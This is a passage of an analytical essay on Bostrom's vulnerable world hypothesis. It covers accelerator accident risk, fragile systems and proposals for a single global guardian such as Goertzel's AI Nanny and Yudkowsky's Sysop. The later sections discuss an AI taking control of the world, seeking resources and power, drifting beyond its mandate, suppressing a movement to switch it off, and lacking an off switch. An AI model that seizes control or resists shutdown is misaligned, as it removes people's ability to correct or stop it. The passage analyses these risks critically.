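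The police would still not need to be nearly perfect, since a mob shrinks as long as they remove members faster than it recruits new ones. They would need to find the mob early and protect people who refuse to join, because recruits who joined out of fear have good reason to leave once they are safe. If the mob acts in the open, this does not require watching everyone all the time. A criminal network that recruits through anonymous online payments and threats would be much harder to detect, and Bostrom's case for intensive surveillance is strongest for such networks.

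## Accidents nobody foresees: strange matter and fragile systems

In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology turns out to be far more dangerous than its users had good reason to think, and they devastate civilization by accident. This requires no attacker or rivalry. In Bostrom's example, "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment destroys the Earth.

Ordinary atomic nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain a third, the strange quark. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how it might become dangerous. Some physicists have suggested that strange matter could be more stable than ordinary matter and that a particle accelerator could produce small, negatively charged clumps of it (strangelets). Nuclei carry a positive charge, so a strangelet would attract them. If it turned each nucleus it absorbed into more strange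 matter, it would grow faster and faster until it had converted the planet.

Bostrom mentions two similar accidents, in which an accelerator makes a stable black hole or causes empty space to collapse into a lower-energy state. He says physicists have analyzed the chance of any of these and found it completely negligible, and he uses strangelets only because they illustrate the type clearly.

A vulnerability is Type-0 only if even well-coordinated actors would have gone ahead. The strangelets case meets this condition more clearly than "Castle Bravissimo", though not perfectly. Bostrom notes that the officials who fund physics may value curiosity more than taxpayers do, and that countries compete for the prestige of large machines. Better coordination might lead to fewer accelerators, but it would not correct a mistake everyone shares.

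### Why neither policing nor governance removes the danger

Preventive policing, as Bostrom defines it, stops people from doing something highly illegal. An accelerator is legal, governments pay for it, and its operators announce their plans years ahead. An officer of the High-tech Panopticon who watched the control room would see technicians doing their jobs and would have no illegal act to prevent.

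Global governance, in his sense, makes states cooperate when they have strong reasons not to. In the strangelets case, they cooperate willingly. CERN, the laboratory near Geneva that runs the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), is an intergovernmental organization that had 21 member states when Johnson (2017) described it in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. If the collider had been dangerous, these states would have funded the disaster together.

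A world authority could forbid the experiment but would not know that it should, because its scientific advisers would say the experiment was safe. Bostrom claims only that strong policing and governance together would stabilize "most vulnerabilities". He also says that leaders with great surveillance powers might be either more or less prone to foolish decisions of this kind.

### How a careful calculation goes wrong

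The Castle Bravo bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6, which shows how a careful calculation can fail. Its designers understood the relevant physics, but their model left out some lithium reactions. Their predicted range of 4 to 8 megatons accounted only for uncertainty within the model.

Ord and colleagues distinguish this from two other ways a scientific argument can fail. The underlying theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. Somebody may also make a mistake in the calculation, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

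When a study puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, it therefore gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a study estimates the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in 10,000 that the study is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of disaster if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the study's estimate. If the disaster would kill all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is about 800, compared with 8 based on the study's estimate alone.

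| Chance that the study is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is | Risk the flaw adds | Compared with a stated risk of 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 times as large |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 100 times as large |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | equal |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 billion | a tenth as large |

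One flawed study in 10,000 is probably an underestimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Those figures come from biomedical research, though, and a safety study for a famous machine should get more checking than an ordinary paper.

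The chance of disaster if the study is flawed matters just as much, but it is much harder to estimate because a bad argument can still have a true conclusion. The safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State relied on a study that put the risk from strangelets below two in a billion per year of operation. The argument took about 30 steps, so a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one error.

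The safety case did have a gap. It relied on the fact that planets and stars have survived billions of years of natural collisions like those in accelerators. But people can only live on a planet that has survived, so they would find themselves on an intact Earth even in a universe where such disasters were common. Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after the machine started running. They estimated the corrected risk at less than one in a trillion per year. If their correction is sound, the machine was even safer than the original study had claimed.

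This episode supports the claim that experts miss important flaws, but it doesn't support putting the chance of disaster as high as one in 1,000 when they do. Ord and colleagues' argument is best read as a limit on how much reassurance a single study can give, and it doesn't show that accelerators are dangerous.

It also seems to prove too much, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world and the risks cancel out. An accelerator is different because physicists can describe how it might cause harm. This answers the pencil objection, but somebody still has to judge which mechanisms are plausible enough to investigate.

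A second, independent argument helps a great deal. If two studies each have a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 100 million, and the risk from flawed arguments in the main example falls to one in 100 billion. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano used this approach in 2008 to assess black holes at the LHC. They argued that any black hole would quickly evaporate. If it did not, it would probably keep its electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped, and survived, charged black holes made by cosmic rays. If black holes were both stable and uncharged, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

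### Independent review and the power to delay

In a Type-0 case, the task is to find an error that a project's own scientists have missed, before they act on it. This differs from catching criminals or enforcing agreements. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations, that researchers reach the same estimate from different theories, and that a red team try to demonstrate a danger while a blue team makes an objective assessment. They think such methods could often reduce the probability of error by several orders of magnitude.

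Independent reviewers are hard to find in a specialized field. Johnson notes that CERN's theory division employed all five members of the group that assessed the LHC's safety, and that about half the world's particle physicists do research at CERN. He also describes how the argument about black holes kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that the LHC might. A CERN group answered in 2003 that any that formed would evaporate, but a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned this the following year, and CERN commissioned new work.

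Johnson suggests that this pattern could be evidence of research aimed at a conclusion chosen beforehand. John Ellis, a CERN theorist, later called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion", but he meant that the cosmic-ray evidence had always settled the question. Good scientists also revise their arguments after criticism. The stronger complaint is about who did the revising. A red team would help because its members need not be neutral, as long as finding a fault would make their reputations.

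More review cannot remove all the uncertainty, because reviewers may have to decide before the decisive evidence exists. In the case of the LHC, nobody had observed a black hole evaporating, and physicists hoped to learn from the collider whether it happens.

They also need the power to delay a project, as the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 illustrates. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) recounts that engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, warned that it was too cold to launch. The engineers could only advise. Their managers at first recommended a delay but overruled them after NASA officials objected, and seven astronauts died. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

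Courts can already halt activities that endanger life. Johnson thinks they have often avoided the problem of uncertainty by treating risks as if experts could calculate them, which works badly when the main risk is that the calculation is wrong. A specialized body that could suspend a project for a fixed period and pay for a second analysis would probably do better.

Such a body would not need to examine most research. Price's rule is that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Bostrom adds that the risk of accidental devastation is usually negligible but may be significant when a technology creates unprecedented conditions. Together these points suggest limiting the body's mandate to projects that create new conditions and could cause global harm. If reviewers found nine out of ten flaws, expected deaths in the main example would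 fall from about 800 to under 90, while most projects would lose only some time.

One laboratory's restraint is not enough if, as Bostrom puts it, an "onrush of incautious actors" follows. If one laboratory abandons an experiment and ten others each have a 10 per cent chance of running it, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent. Global governance could help by making a delay binding everywhere. Enforcing the delay would be fairly easy for a machine like the LHC, which needs a 27-kilometre tunnel and enough electricity for a medium-sized city. If the experiment were cheap, the authority would need something closer to the surveillance in the easy-nukes case.

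### Mapping inventions in advance

Ćirković's proposed map of possible technologies could give reviewers more time by showing years ahead which lines of research to examine. He thinks Bostrom focuses too much on controlling inventions after they appear, even though the semi-anarchic condition already includes the haphazard way people invent things. Directing invention itself would address the problem at its source.

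He argues that technology is easier to map than abstract science or art because engineers develop it in steps, each building on neighbouring technologies. Researchers in exploratory engineering already try to work out which future devices known physics would allow.

One objection is that the task is too complex. An unpredicted technology probably has weak links to existing knowledge, and some of its dangers may come from its effects on society, which are harder to model than an explosion. Ćirković replies that people have often been wrong about what is impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte thought nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of, and Orville Wright said that no aircraft would fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković concludes that it is up to sceptics to prove that the map is impossible.

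Ćirković's examples are all failed predictions of impossibility, so they leave out the projects that really were impossible or took centuries. He concedes that they do not show the problem can be solved. They are a fair reason to try, since even a partial map might identify some dangers, but a government could not rely on the map until someone had shown that it worked.

The map has a more specific weakness against Type-0 dangers. Its makers would use the same physics as the people who assess experiments, so they would share their mistakes. A map made in 1954 would have shown hydrogen bombs with lithium fuel, but probably with the wrong yield. The map would be more useful for marking where knowledge is limited, so that reviewers could concentrate there.

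Ćirković also mentions that settling space would let people test risky technologies far from civilization, though he accepts that this will not happen soon. Distance would protect the Earth from a strangelet that consumed another planet, but it would give no lasting protection against a collapse of empty space, which would spread at the speed of light.

### Collapse without a destructive invention

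All these measures are meant to find a single dangerous project. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* describes a danger that comes from the accumulation of useful projects. It adds a fifth possibility to Bostrom's four types, in which no single ball from the urn is black but the white and gray ones together make civilization fragile. Manheim proposes that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

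If a system needs all its parts and the parts fail independently, it becomes more likely to fail as the number of parts grows. With a 0.1 per cent chance of failure per part each year, a system of 100 parts has a 9.5 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and a system of 1,000 parts has a 63 per cent chance. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could often borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may depend on satellites, computer chips and remote servers. Manheim suggests that if the servers fail, a dairy farmer may not know what feed is in stock and may be unable to feed the cows.

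Backups can solve this. If each of the 1,000 parts had an independent backup that was just as reliable, the chance of the system failing would fall from 63 to 0.1 per cent. But Manheim expects companies to buy too few backups. Suppose a company worth $10 million has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, and its failure would cost other people $1 billion. A backup that removed the risk would be worth $100,000 a year to the company and $10.1 million a year to everyone combined. Resilience is therefore a public good, and companies underinvest in it because, like drivers who burn too much petrol, they don't take full account of the effects on other people.

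The hypothesis assumes that at least one critical system, such as agriculture or transport, keeps becoming more efficient and less resilient. It also assumes that people do not become so rich that backups cost them almost nothing, and that weaknesses remain hard to find. Even then, Manheim says, a collapse requires three more conditions:

- People can no longer return to simpler systems, because they have discarded the old equipment and lost the skills to use it.
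- Failures are rare enough for systems to become far more complex than anyone can maintain or replace before one occurs.
- Failures spread from one system to another, or many systems depend on the same part.

A moderate effort to improve reliability could therefore make things worse, because failures would become rarer while the systems that eventually failed became larger.

Systems that seem independent do sometimes rely on the same part. After the Japanese tsunami of 2011, car manufacturers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory, which had shut down. But a paint shortage is far from a collapse of civilization. Engineers also learn from failures, and Manheim acknowledges that they have made computer networks robust by design. Complexity can protect people too, since a region that loses its harvest can now import food from another continent.

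His evidence suggests that occasional large disruptions are likely, but it does not establish that the risk of total collapse keeps rising. The weakest step in the argument is the claim that simpler alternatives disappear. Farmers without computers would produce less food at first, but many people would still know how to grow it. The hypothesis is more convincing for systems that people could not run by hand even for a few weeks, such as a continental electricity grid.

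### Whether central control would help

Manheim thinks restricting technological development and establishing effective global governance could each greatly reduce the danger. Policing and changing people's motives would not, because nobody intends the harm. He also wants funders to support technologies that increase resilience, and researchers to consider how a new technology's failure would affect other systems.

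Unlike companies, an authority could compare confidential supplier lists and discover that a whole industry depended on one factory. It could also require stockpiles and backups, so that a careful company would not lose business to a careless one. These powers resemble a bank regulator's and involve no surveillance of private life.

Central control can also create the weakness it is supposed to remove. Bostrom warns that global governance could produce a world order with a "single point of failure". He means political capture, but the risk also applies to technology. If one authority ran the world's electricity grid or chose one operating system for every hospital, a single mistake could affect all of them at once. Systems built by different manufacturers can also share a weakness if they use the same technique. Manheim cites a security flaw that affected every computer processor using a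 particular method of guessing the next instruction. Ecosystems are often more resilient because several species can do the same job and do not all die of the same disease.

The authority should therefore set standards for resilience and leave many different organizations to run critical systems. A rule that no country may buy more than a third of its fertilizer from one supplier would reduce fragility, while a world fertilizer agency would probably increase it. Several independent panels should likewise review dangerous experiments. If three panels each missed 20 per cent of flaws, independently of one another, all three would miss only 0.8 per cent. But if any panel could stop a project and each wrongly stopped 10 per cent of safe ones, together they would stop 27 per cent of safe projects, so the added safety would block some useful research.

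Diversity is harder to combine with the policing that Type-1 dangers require. If the whole world used one surveillance system, a faulty software update could disable it everywhere, and every attacker who was ready that day might succeed. Separate national systems would rarely fail together. But some would be worse than others, and when one pathogen release could kill billions, everyone's safety would depend on the weakest system.

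## One guardian with every power: the AI Nanny and the dominant superpower

Several writers have proposed a single body with enough power to prevent every kind of catastrophe. Some would make this guardian an artificial intelligence, and others a powerful state. Either would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because no other agency could overrule it. The proposals differ in how much authority the guardian would have and whether anybody could correct it.

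### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel lists a guardian's powers and duties unusually explicitly. He expects a Singularity, in which machines far more intelligent than people transform the world, and thinks nobody yet knows how to make it go well. He therefore suggests building a weaker machine to keep the planet under control while people work on the problem.

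The Nanny would be more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people exceed apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide, both online and in physical places. It would act through a very large number of robots and through connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in buildings. It would choose whatever actions it calculated would best achieve a fixed set of goals:

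1. A strong inhibition against changing its own goals.
2. A strong inhibition against changing its own intelligence quickly.
3. A duty to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
4. A duty to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of things like food, water and housing.
5. A duty to prevent the development of technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals.
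6. A strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew in advance.
7. A duty to stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it has misunderstood its goals.

The AI Nanny would do far more than a minimal singleton. Stopping a pandemic protects people, but ending disease and scarcity would give the Nanny a large role in medicine, farming and housing. Goertzel does not list preventing mass murder as a separate goal, so that protection would have to follow from the goals of ending involuntary death and blocking threatening technologies.

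He chose the name because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. The 200-year term is arbitrary. If people still did not know how to create a safe superintelligence by the end of it, they could start the Nanny again, but if they found out after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180. A later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity permanently. Even the temporary version would eventually hand control to a more powerful machine rather than back to people.

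Goertzel argues from five premises:

- Nobody can practically halt the advance of technology.
- Technology lets individuals and groups do more and more damage with fewer resources.
- People will become less able to monitor technology and prevent disasters.
- A Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity.
- A permanent or very long ban on new technology is undesirable.

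Most of these resemble Bostrom's reasons for strengthening policing and governance. The claim that a Nanny is easier to build is the weakest. According to *Nanny AI*, an online reference entry, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of programming a Friendly AI, one that reliably acts in humanity's interests.

Goertzel finds it implausible that an AI Nanny could be harder to build than a Friendly AI. A Friendly AI would have to keep its goals while rewriting itself into something vastly more intelligent, and the Nanny would not rewrite itself. That does avoid one hard problem. But somebody would still have to specify goals for a machine that controls the world's robot factories, and a mistake could be disastrous even if the machine never became more intelligent.

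Goertzel concedes that nobody has a perfect solution to that problem. The last goal on his list is meant to help, but he admits that the Nanny might misinterpret it too. He advises learning how such a machine behaves before giving it much power. He replies with just "Oops" to the objection that somebody might not notice a fatal flaw until after the Nanny had taken control.

### The Sysop and the unnoticed enforcer

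A decade earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) had described a guardian with a smaller mandate and much greater power. This was the Sysop, named after the system operator who administers a computer system. It would be a superintelligent AI that acted as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. People could ask it for anything, including superintelligence for themselves, within a few basic rules. They could not have it kill someone, give them more than their share of resources or upgrade anyone's mind against that person's will.

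People would own their share of matter but control it only through the Sysop, much as a computer program needs the operating system's permission to open a file. The Sysop would not need to chase or arrest anyone, because an attempt to violate somebody's rights would produce an error message. Gordon Worley (2001), in *Sysop vs. Liberty*, quotes this rule and objects that the Sysop could forbid him to use material that he owned and that his own machines had made.

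In a 2000 message, *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky argued for the Sysop by imagining a thousand people who have copied their minds into computers and become superintelligent. If attacking is easier than defending, they will fight until one of them controls everything. But because a thousand times as much matter does not bring a thousand times as much enjoyment, they would all do better to divide the resources equally. None of them could trust another to enforce the agreement, so they would need a neutral machine to do it.

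If enjoyment grows with the square root of resources, a one in 1,000 chance of winning the whole Solar System is worth 0.001 of the enjoyment it could provide. A guaranteed thousandth is worth about 0.032, more than 30 times as much. But a mind that put its chance of winning above 3.2 per cent would prefer fighting to an equal division, and a leading state might refuse a similar arrangement for the same reason.

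Yudkowsky objected to names such as "Custodian" for the Sysop because he did not think of it as a ruler. He argued in *Re: The Politics of Dancing* (2001) that a nonhuman mind with no wish to boss people about could be as reliable a safeguard as a law of physics that made interference impossible. He presented the Sysop as a prediction of what a Friendly superintelligence might choose to become, and left the decision to the superintelligence.

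Bostrom's "subtle enforcer" is similar to the Sysop. He warns against assuming that every singleton would share the faults of a large bureaucracy, such as inefficiency, micromanagement and a tendency to expand its own powers, though he accepts that some would. The Sysop would have a small mandate, and people might notice it as little as they notice gravity, but it would have total power, including control over every object they touched.

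### A dominant superpower

A human institution could also do the job. Bostrom observes that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, a single state would suffice if it were dominant enough to impose a stabilization scheme on everyone else. The hypothesis concerns only whether civilization avoids devastation, so such a state could suffice and still govern the world very badly.

Ordinary military superiority would not be enough to stabilize the world. Even with a nuclear monopoly, the United States did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, and it later held back from crippling China's nuclear programme. For as long as the danger lasted, the dominant state would have to be able to overrule other governments on matters they considered vital, with sacrifices its own people would accept.

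*Narrow AI Nanny* proposes a way to gain that kind of dominance. The intelligence services of a nuclear superpower would use narrow AI, which is built for particular tasks, to gain a decisive advantage over other states. They would then set up worldwide surveillance, with "AI police" that could predict and stop attacks and prevent anyone from creating a more general AI without authorization. The proposal responds to Goertzel, whose Nanny would be superintelligent and therefore hard to control. Narrow AI would be easier to control, but the world would have to trust the intelligence services that controlled it.

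### What each guardian could prevent

The table applies these proposals to the earlier cases, on the assumption that each guardian works as its designers intend.

| Danger | AI Nanny | Sysop | Dominant superpower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy bombs and pathogens | Most attacks, using surveillance and robots | All, by making the weapons fail | Most, if it polices every country |
| Safe nuclear first strike | Yes, if it can disable the weapons | Yes | Only strikes by other states |
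| Race to deploy a risky technology | Yes, once it is running | Yes, once it is running | Yes, but it judges its own projects |
| Worse global warming | Only if most people allow it | Yes, if its rules cover pollution | Yes, if it also cuts its own emissions |
| Strange-matter accident | Only if it finds the error | Only if it finds the error | Only if its scientists find the error |
| Fragile systems | Partly, but everything would depend on it | Partly, but everything would depend on it | Partly, by setting standards |

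The Nanny's great advantage against lone attackers would be constant attention. An officer of the High-tech Panopticon would hardly ever see a real plotter and could get bored, whereas a machine could examine every alarm with the same care. It might already have a robot in the building, but a person with glass, metal and a battery might finish the bomb before the robot reached them. Nobody has shown that any system could miss fewer than one attacker in 80, let alone one in 800,000. The Sysop could stop the bomb from working, but no known technology could give a machine that much control over matter.

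A superpower would have to police its own citizens as strictly as it policed everyone else. If it had 4 per cent of the world's people and exempted them, about 320 of the 8,000 would-be attackers in the easy-nukes example would go unwatched. That is more than three times the number of cities the world was willing to lose.

Both machines could prevent a nuclear first strike by any state if they could disable the weapons. A superpower could prevent wars between other states by threatening overwhelming retaliation, but nobody could threaten it in the same way. It would no longer have to attack out of fear, but if it expected to profit from a war, it would have less reason to hold back than any nuclear state has today.

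Dominance would also give the superpower little reason to cut corners when building a risky technology, because a developer with a secure lead can take its time. The superpower would still decide how much risk to impose on everyone else. The Nanny has a more basic problem, because building it would itself be a race to deploy a risky technology. Goertzel compares the Nanny's task of spotting dangerous inventions to a clever person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. The comparison may be fair once the Nanny is running, but an unfinished Nanny can't protect against a rival that completes a more powerful machine first.

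The Nanny's safeguards could keep it from stopping global warming in time. If the warming were delayed, most people might not believe in it and might oppose an expensive ban on fossil fuels. Because the Nanny is inhibited against defying a strong majority, it would be discouraged from imposing the ban until it was too late. A superpower could compel other countries to cut their emissions, but it might not want to cut its own, as the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement suggests.

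Accidents are the hardest case for all three. In *Re: Sysop yet again* (2001), Jeff Bone listed dangers that a Sysop might not foresee, including an accidental black hole and a collapse of empty space set off by a particle accelerator. He was answering Brian Atkins, who had written that a guardian would be worth having even if it prevented only 10 per cent of bad events. That is reasonable if the guardian is harmless, but otherwise its benefits have to be weighed against the new dangers it brings.

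A message from the same period, *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, describes one of these dangers. While searching for threats, the Sysop might run into one that destroys everyone because the Sysop had kept people too close together for their own safety. If people had been free to scatter, some might have survived. A defender replied that the Sysop would warn everyone it could and might reconsider the whole arrangement. That would help against a slow danger but not against a collapse of empty space, which no warning could outrun.

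### Failure without a rival

Any state can become tyrannical or foolish, but Bostrom points out that other societies limit the damage. A stagnating country may fall behind its competitors, foreign governments may intervene, and some of its people may leave. New technology may arrive from abroad, and successful societies may inspire reformers. East Germans, for example, could compare their lives with those of West Germans, and many fled. A bad singleton would face none of these outside pressures. Bostrom adds that with advanced surveillance and mind-control technology, it might be able to suppress every internal challenge and last forever.

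He suggests that a good singleton could reduce the danger by deliberately preserving variety among societies and regions. This would help a well-meaning guardian notice its mistakes by comparing the results of different policies. It offers much less protection against a bad guardian, which could abolish the variety whenever it became inconvenient.

A guardian could also drift beyond its mandate. The Nanny could do so through its duty to block threatening technologies, since almost anything that weakened it would threaten its other goals. It might block encryption, for example, because encryption hides people's messages. Bostrom uses "technology" broadly enough to include ideologies and institutional designs, so the Nanny might even suppress a political movement that wanted to switch it off. Taking its instructions literally could lead it to do this without any selfish motive.

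Goertzel answers the fear of corruption by arguing that power corrupts people because of human psychology, so it need not corrupt machines. Yudkowsky made a similar argument, adding that an AI would be no more likely to become corrupt than a robot would be to lust after women. They are probably right that a machine would not automatically inherit human greed. But their argument does not address a machine whose designers gave it slightly wrong goals, and it does not apply to a superpower, whose officials are human.

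The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel replied that this applies mainly to an AI competing with others of similar strength, whereas the Nanny would have no equals. But Omohundro's central point is that resources help with almost any goal, with or without competitors. A Nanny trying to abolish disease, for example, could always use more laboratories.

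An off switch would be the obvious protection, but it would give enormous power to whoever held it. Yudkowsky considered giving the programmers an override but decided that the anxiety it would cause outweighed the danger of not having one. Goertzel thinks the Nanny's developers would avoid building a secret override because others might suspect them and torture them for the password. This is a poor safeguard, since torture would only transfer control to the torturers. His other suggestion, an open, international and democratic project, is much better, but it requires more cooperation than governments have yet managed.

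Jim Fehlinger, another participant in the Sysop debates, asked what would happen if the machine changed in some unforeseen way over a very long time. In *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* (2001), Yudkowsky replied that a Friendly superintelligence would give up the role if it no longer served people well. That is reassuring if only the circumstances change, but a machine whose judgement has gone wrong may not recognize that it should step down.

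Another objection applies even to a guardian that never fails. Bone held that safety always takes away some liberty, and that "most perfect universe", Atkins's phrase for the Sysop's aim, was too vague for everyone to agree on. Yudkowsky answers that a mind with no interest in people's private lives leaves them as free as if it did not exist. Whether that is true depends on what freedom means. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree when somebody else has unchecked power over them, even if that power is never used. Someone who shares his view could not accept the Sysop, though someone who cares only about actual interference could.

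### The danger of war while a guardian is being built

A guardian has to become supreme before it can protect anyone, and other states may try to prevent that. Bostrom warns that trying to create a singleton by force could be very harmful if its opponents had significant powers of their own, and that trying to prevent one could sometimes be harmful too. Goertzel finds it conceivable that one party could install the Nanny without asking permission, or that the most powerful governments could bring it about by cooperating more closely than they do now. He expects cooperation to become easier as the dangers become more obvious.

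A variation on the earlier first-strike game shows how the unilateral route could provoke sabotage or even war. Suppose a government counts a nuclear first strike against it as a loss of 100 and permanent subordination to a foreign guardian as a loss of 50. If it could reliably sabotage the project at a loss of 10, it would do so once it thought the project had more than a 20 per cent chance of success. It would not start an open war, which would mean a loss of 90. But if it thought subordination was as bad as a first strike, it would prefer even war to letting the project continue once it put the chance of success above 90 per cent.

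Builders acting unilaterally would fear sabotage, which would give them a reason to hurry and to keep the project secret. They would then have less time and fewer outsiders to find mistakes in the machine's goals. A cooperative project would avoid most of this, but governments able to agree on who should control the whole world could probably also agree on narrower measures, such as limits on particular weapons, and so would have less need for a guardian.

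Goertzel's optimism about cooperation has some basis. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and he thinks a catastrophe could increase support for a singleton. But neither organization could overrule a great power, and a guardian meant to prevent catastrophes would be much less useful if it took one to create it.

### Existential security and who defines humanity

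A different criticism concerns the idea of protecting humanity as a whole. Nathan Sears's *Existential Security* (2020) proposed a new framework for security policy. National security protects states and human security protects individuals, whereas existential security would protect humanity's survival from dangers that people create. Sears wanted states and global institutions to provide it through mutual restraint, resilience and a wide range of capabilities, and to plan across generations.

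Hobson and Corry welcome this as an early serious attempt to connect security theory with the study of existential risk, but they worry about where it could lead. They draw on securitization theory, which holds that calling something a security matter means claiming that a valued object faces a threat to its existence, and that this claim justifies exceptional measures. Governments have long made such claims on behalf of the nation. Hobson and Corry doubt that Sears can apply the same logic to the planet without also importing the idea of a global state.

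Hobson and Corry also object to treating humanity as a single group with a single interest. People differ greatly in how much they contribute to dangers and how badly they would suffer from them, and powerful groups have often decided who counted as fully human or civilized. They fear that a "global security elite" would speak for humanity in ways that extended existing hierarchies.

Another objection is that exceptional measures have no obvious limit if they are justified against risks as well as threats. A threat is direct and imminent, like an approaching army, while a risk is a condition that might lead to harm at some point, and almost everything carries some risk. The Nanny's duty to block any technology that might threaten its goals is a measure against risk, and so is surveillance that governments prepare before anyone has found an easy weapon.

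These objections are strongest against a dominant superpower. Such a state would decide what counted as an emergency and which countries were delinquent, and it could easily confuse its own interests with those of humanity. The objections have less force against Sears, because mutual restraint between states is different from rule by one of them. Treaties can also protect everyone without giving anyone supreme power, as the Montreal Protocol does.

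A defender of stronger institutions could add that a pathogen able to kill billions would be dangerous no matter how people defined humanity. Hobson and Corry do not explain how else the world should stop such a pathogen. Their critique gives good reasons to care about who would hold protective powers and how others could challenge them, but it does not show that the world can do without those powers.

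### Hanson's reply and the balance of reasons

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper, in which Bostrom said he would write almost nothing about the downsides of stronger policing and governance, partly because people already knew them well. Hanson thinks this is unbalanced. He argues that if imagining the distant future can reveal new reasons for more governance, it can also reveal new reasons against it, and that researchers should look for both.

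Hanson also recalls that legal experts advise against changing the law on the basis of extreme cases, since "bad cases make bad law." He suspects that reasoning about policy from unlikely disasters may go wrong in the same way. It may be very hard to weigh the improbable catastrophes that call for more governance against those that more governance could cause. He adds that existing institutions seem to handle extreme scenarios especially badly, citing the policy response to alarming predictions about nanotechnology. He would rather improve governance so that people could gain more of its benefits with fewer drawbacks.

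The saying applies better to a general guardian than to a narrow rule. A ban on mail-order pathogens mostly affects people who want pathogens, while a guardian with every power would affect everyone every day, even during centuries when no catastrophe was near. However, courts can wait for ordinary cases to arise, but a society can't wait for civilization to be destroyed and then learn from the experience.

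Hanson also doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous, since he has not seen data showing such a trend. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who plotted a measure of weapons' lethality over time. The deadliest weapons became much deadlier up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and heavy weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

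This is a serious problem for Goertzel, who calls the growing power of small groups a clear trend and makes it one of his five premises. It matters less for Bostrom, whose concern is that a future invention could break with past trends. In 1933 nobody could have predicted from earlier weapons how hard it would be to build a nuclear bomb. But without a trend, people have less reason to think the dangerous invention is near, which weakens the case for building a guardian soon.

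Bostrom writes in the published article that his considerations "by no means settle" whether mass surveillance or a more unipolar world would be desirable, because other important factors would also have to be weighed. This answers the charge that he simply recommends a world state, but it does not help a government decide what to do, because the decision depends on those other factors, which he leaves for others to weigh.

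The case for a guardian depends heavily on how large the risks are with and without one. If civilization without a guardian faces a 0.1 per cent chance of devastation each year, the risk over the Nanny's 200 years is roughly 18 per cent. A guardian that removed this risk completely but had a one in five chance of becoming a permanent tyranny would be a bad choice. If the yearly risk were 1 per cent, the total would be about 87 per cent, and the same guardian would look much better.

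Goertzel rightly says that the question is whether the Nanny would be better than the alternatives, but nobody has a reliable figure for either side of that comparison. The years of nuclear peace barely help us distinguish a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent from one of 1 per cent, and no one has built a guardian whose failures could be counted. The calculation also treats devastation and a bad singleton as equally bad. Humanity could recover from some kinds of devastation, whereas a bad singleton might be permanent, so the guardian would have to be safer than the calculation implies.

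## The cases compared: one capacity or several

The AI Nanny, the Sysop and a dominant superpower would each hold every protective power at once. Concentrating those powers is easier to justify if the dangers all require much the same work. The table compares the dangers using the invented figures from earlier: 8,000 would-be attackers with easy bombs, 1,600 teams able to make a pathogen, a mob that doubles every week, and a climate that collapses once half of humanity pollutes.

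| Case | Who must be watched | Failures the world could survive | When to act | Force needed | Who condemns the act | Which states must take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy nuclear bomb | Everybody | 1 attacker in 80 | Before | Police within minutes | Almost everybody | Nearly all |
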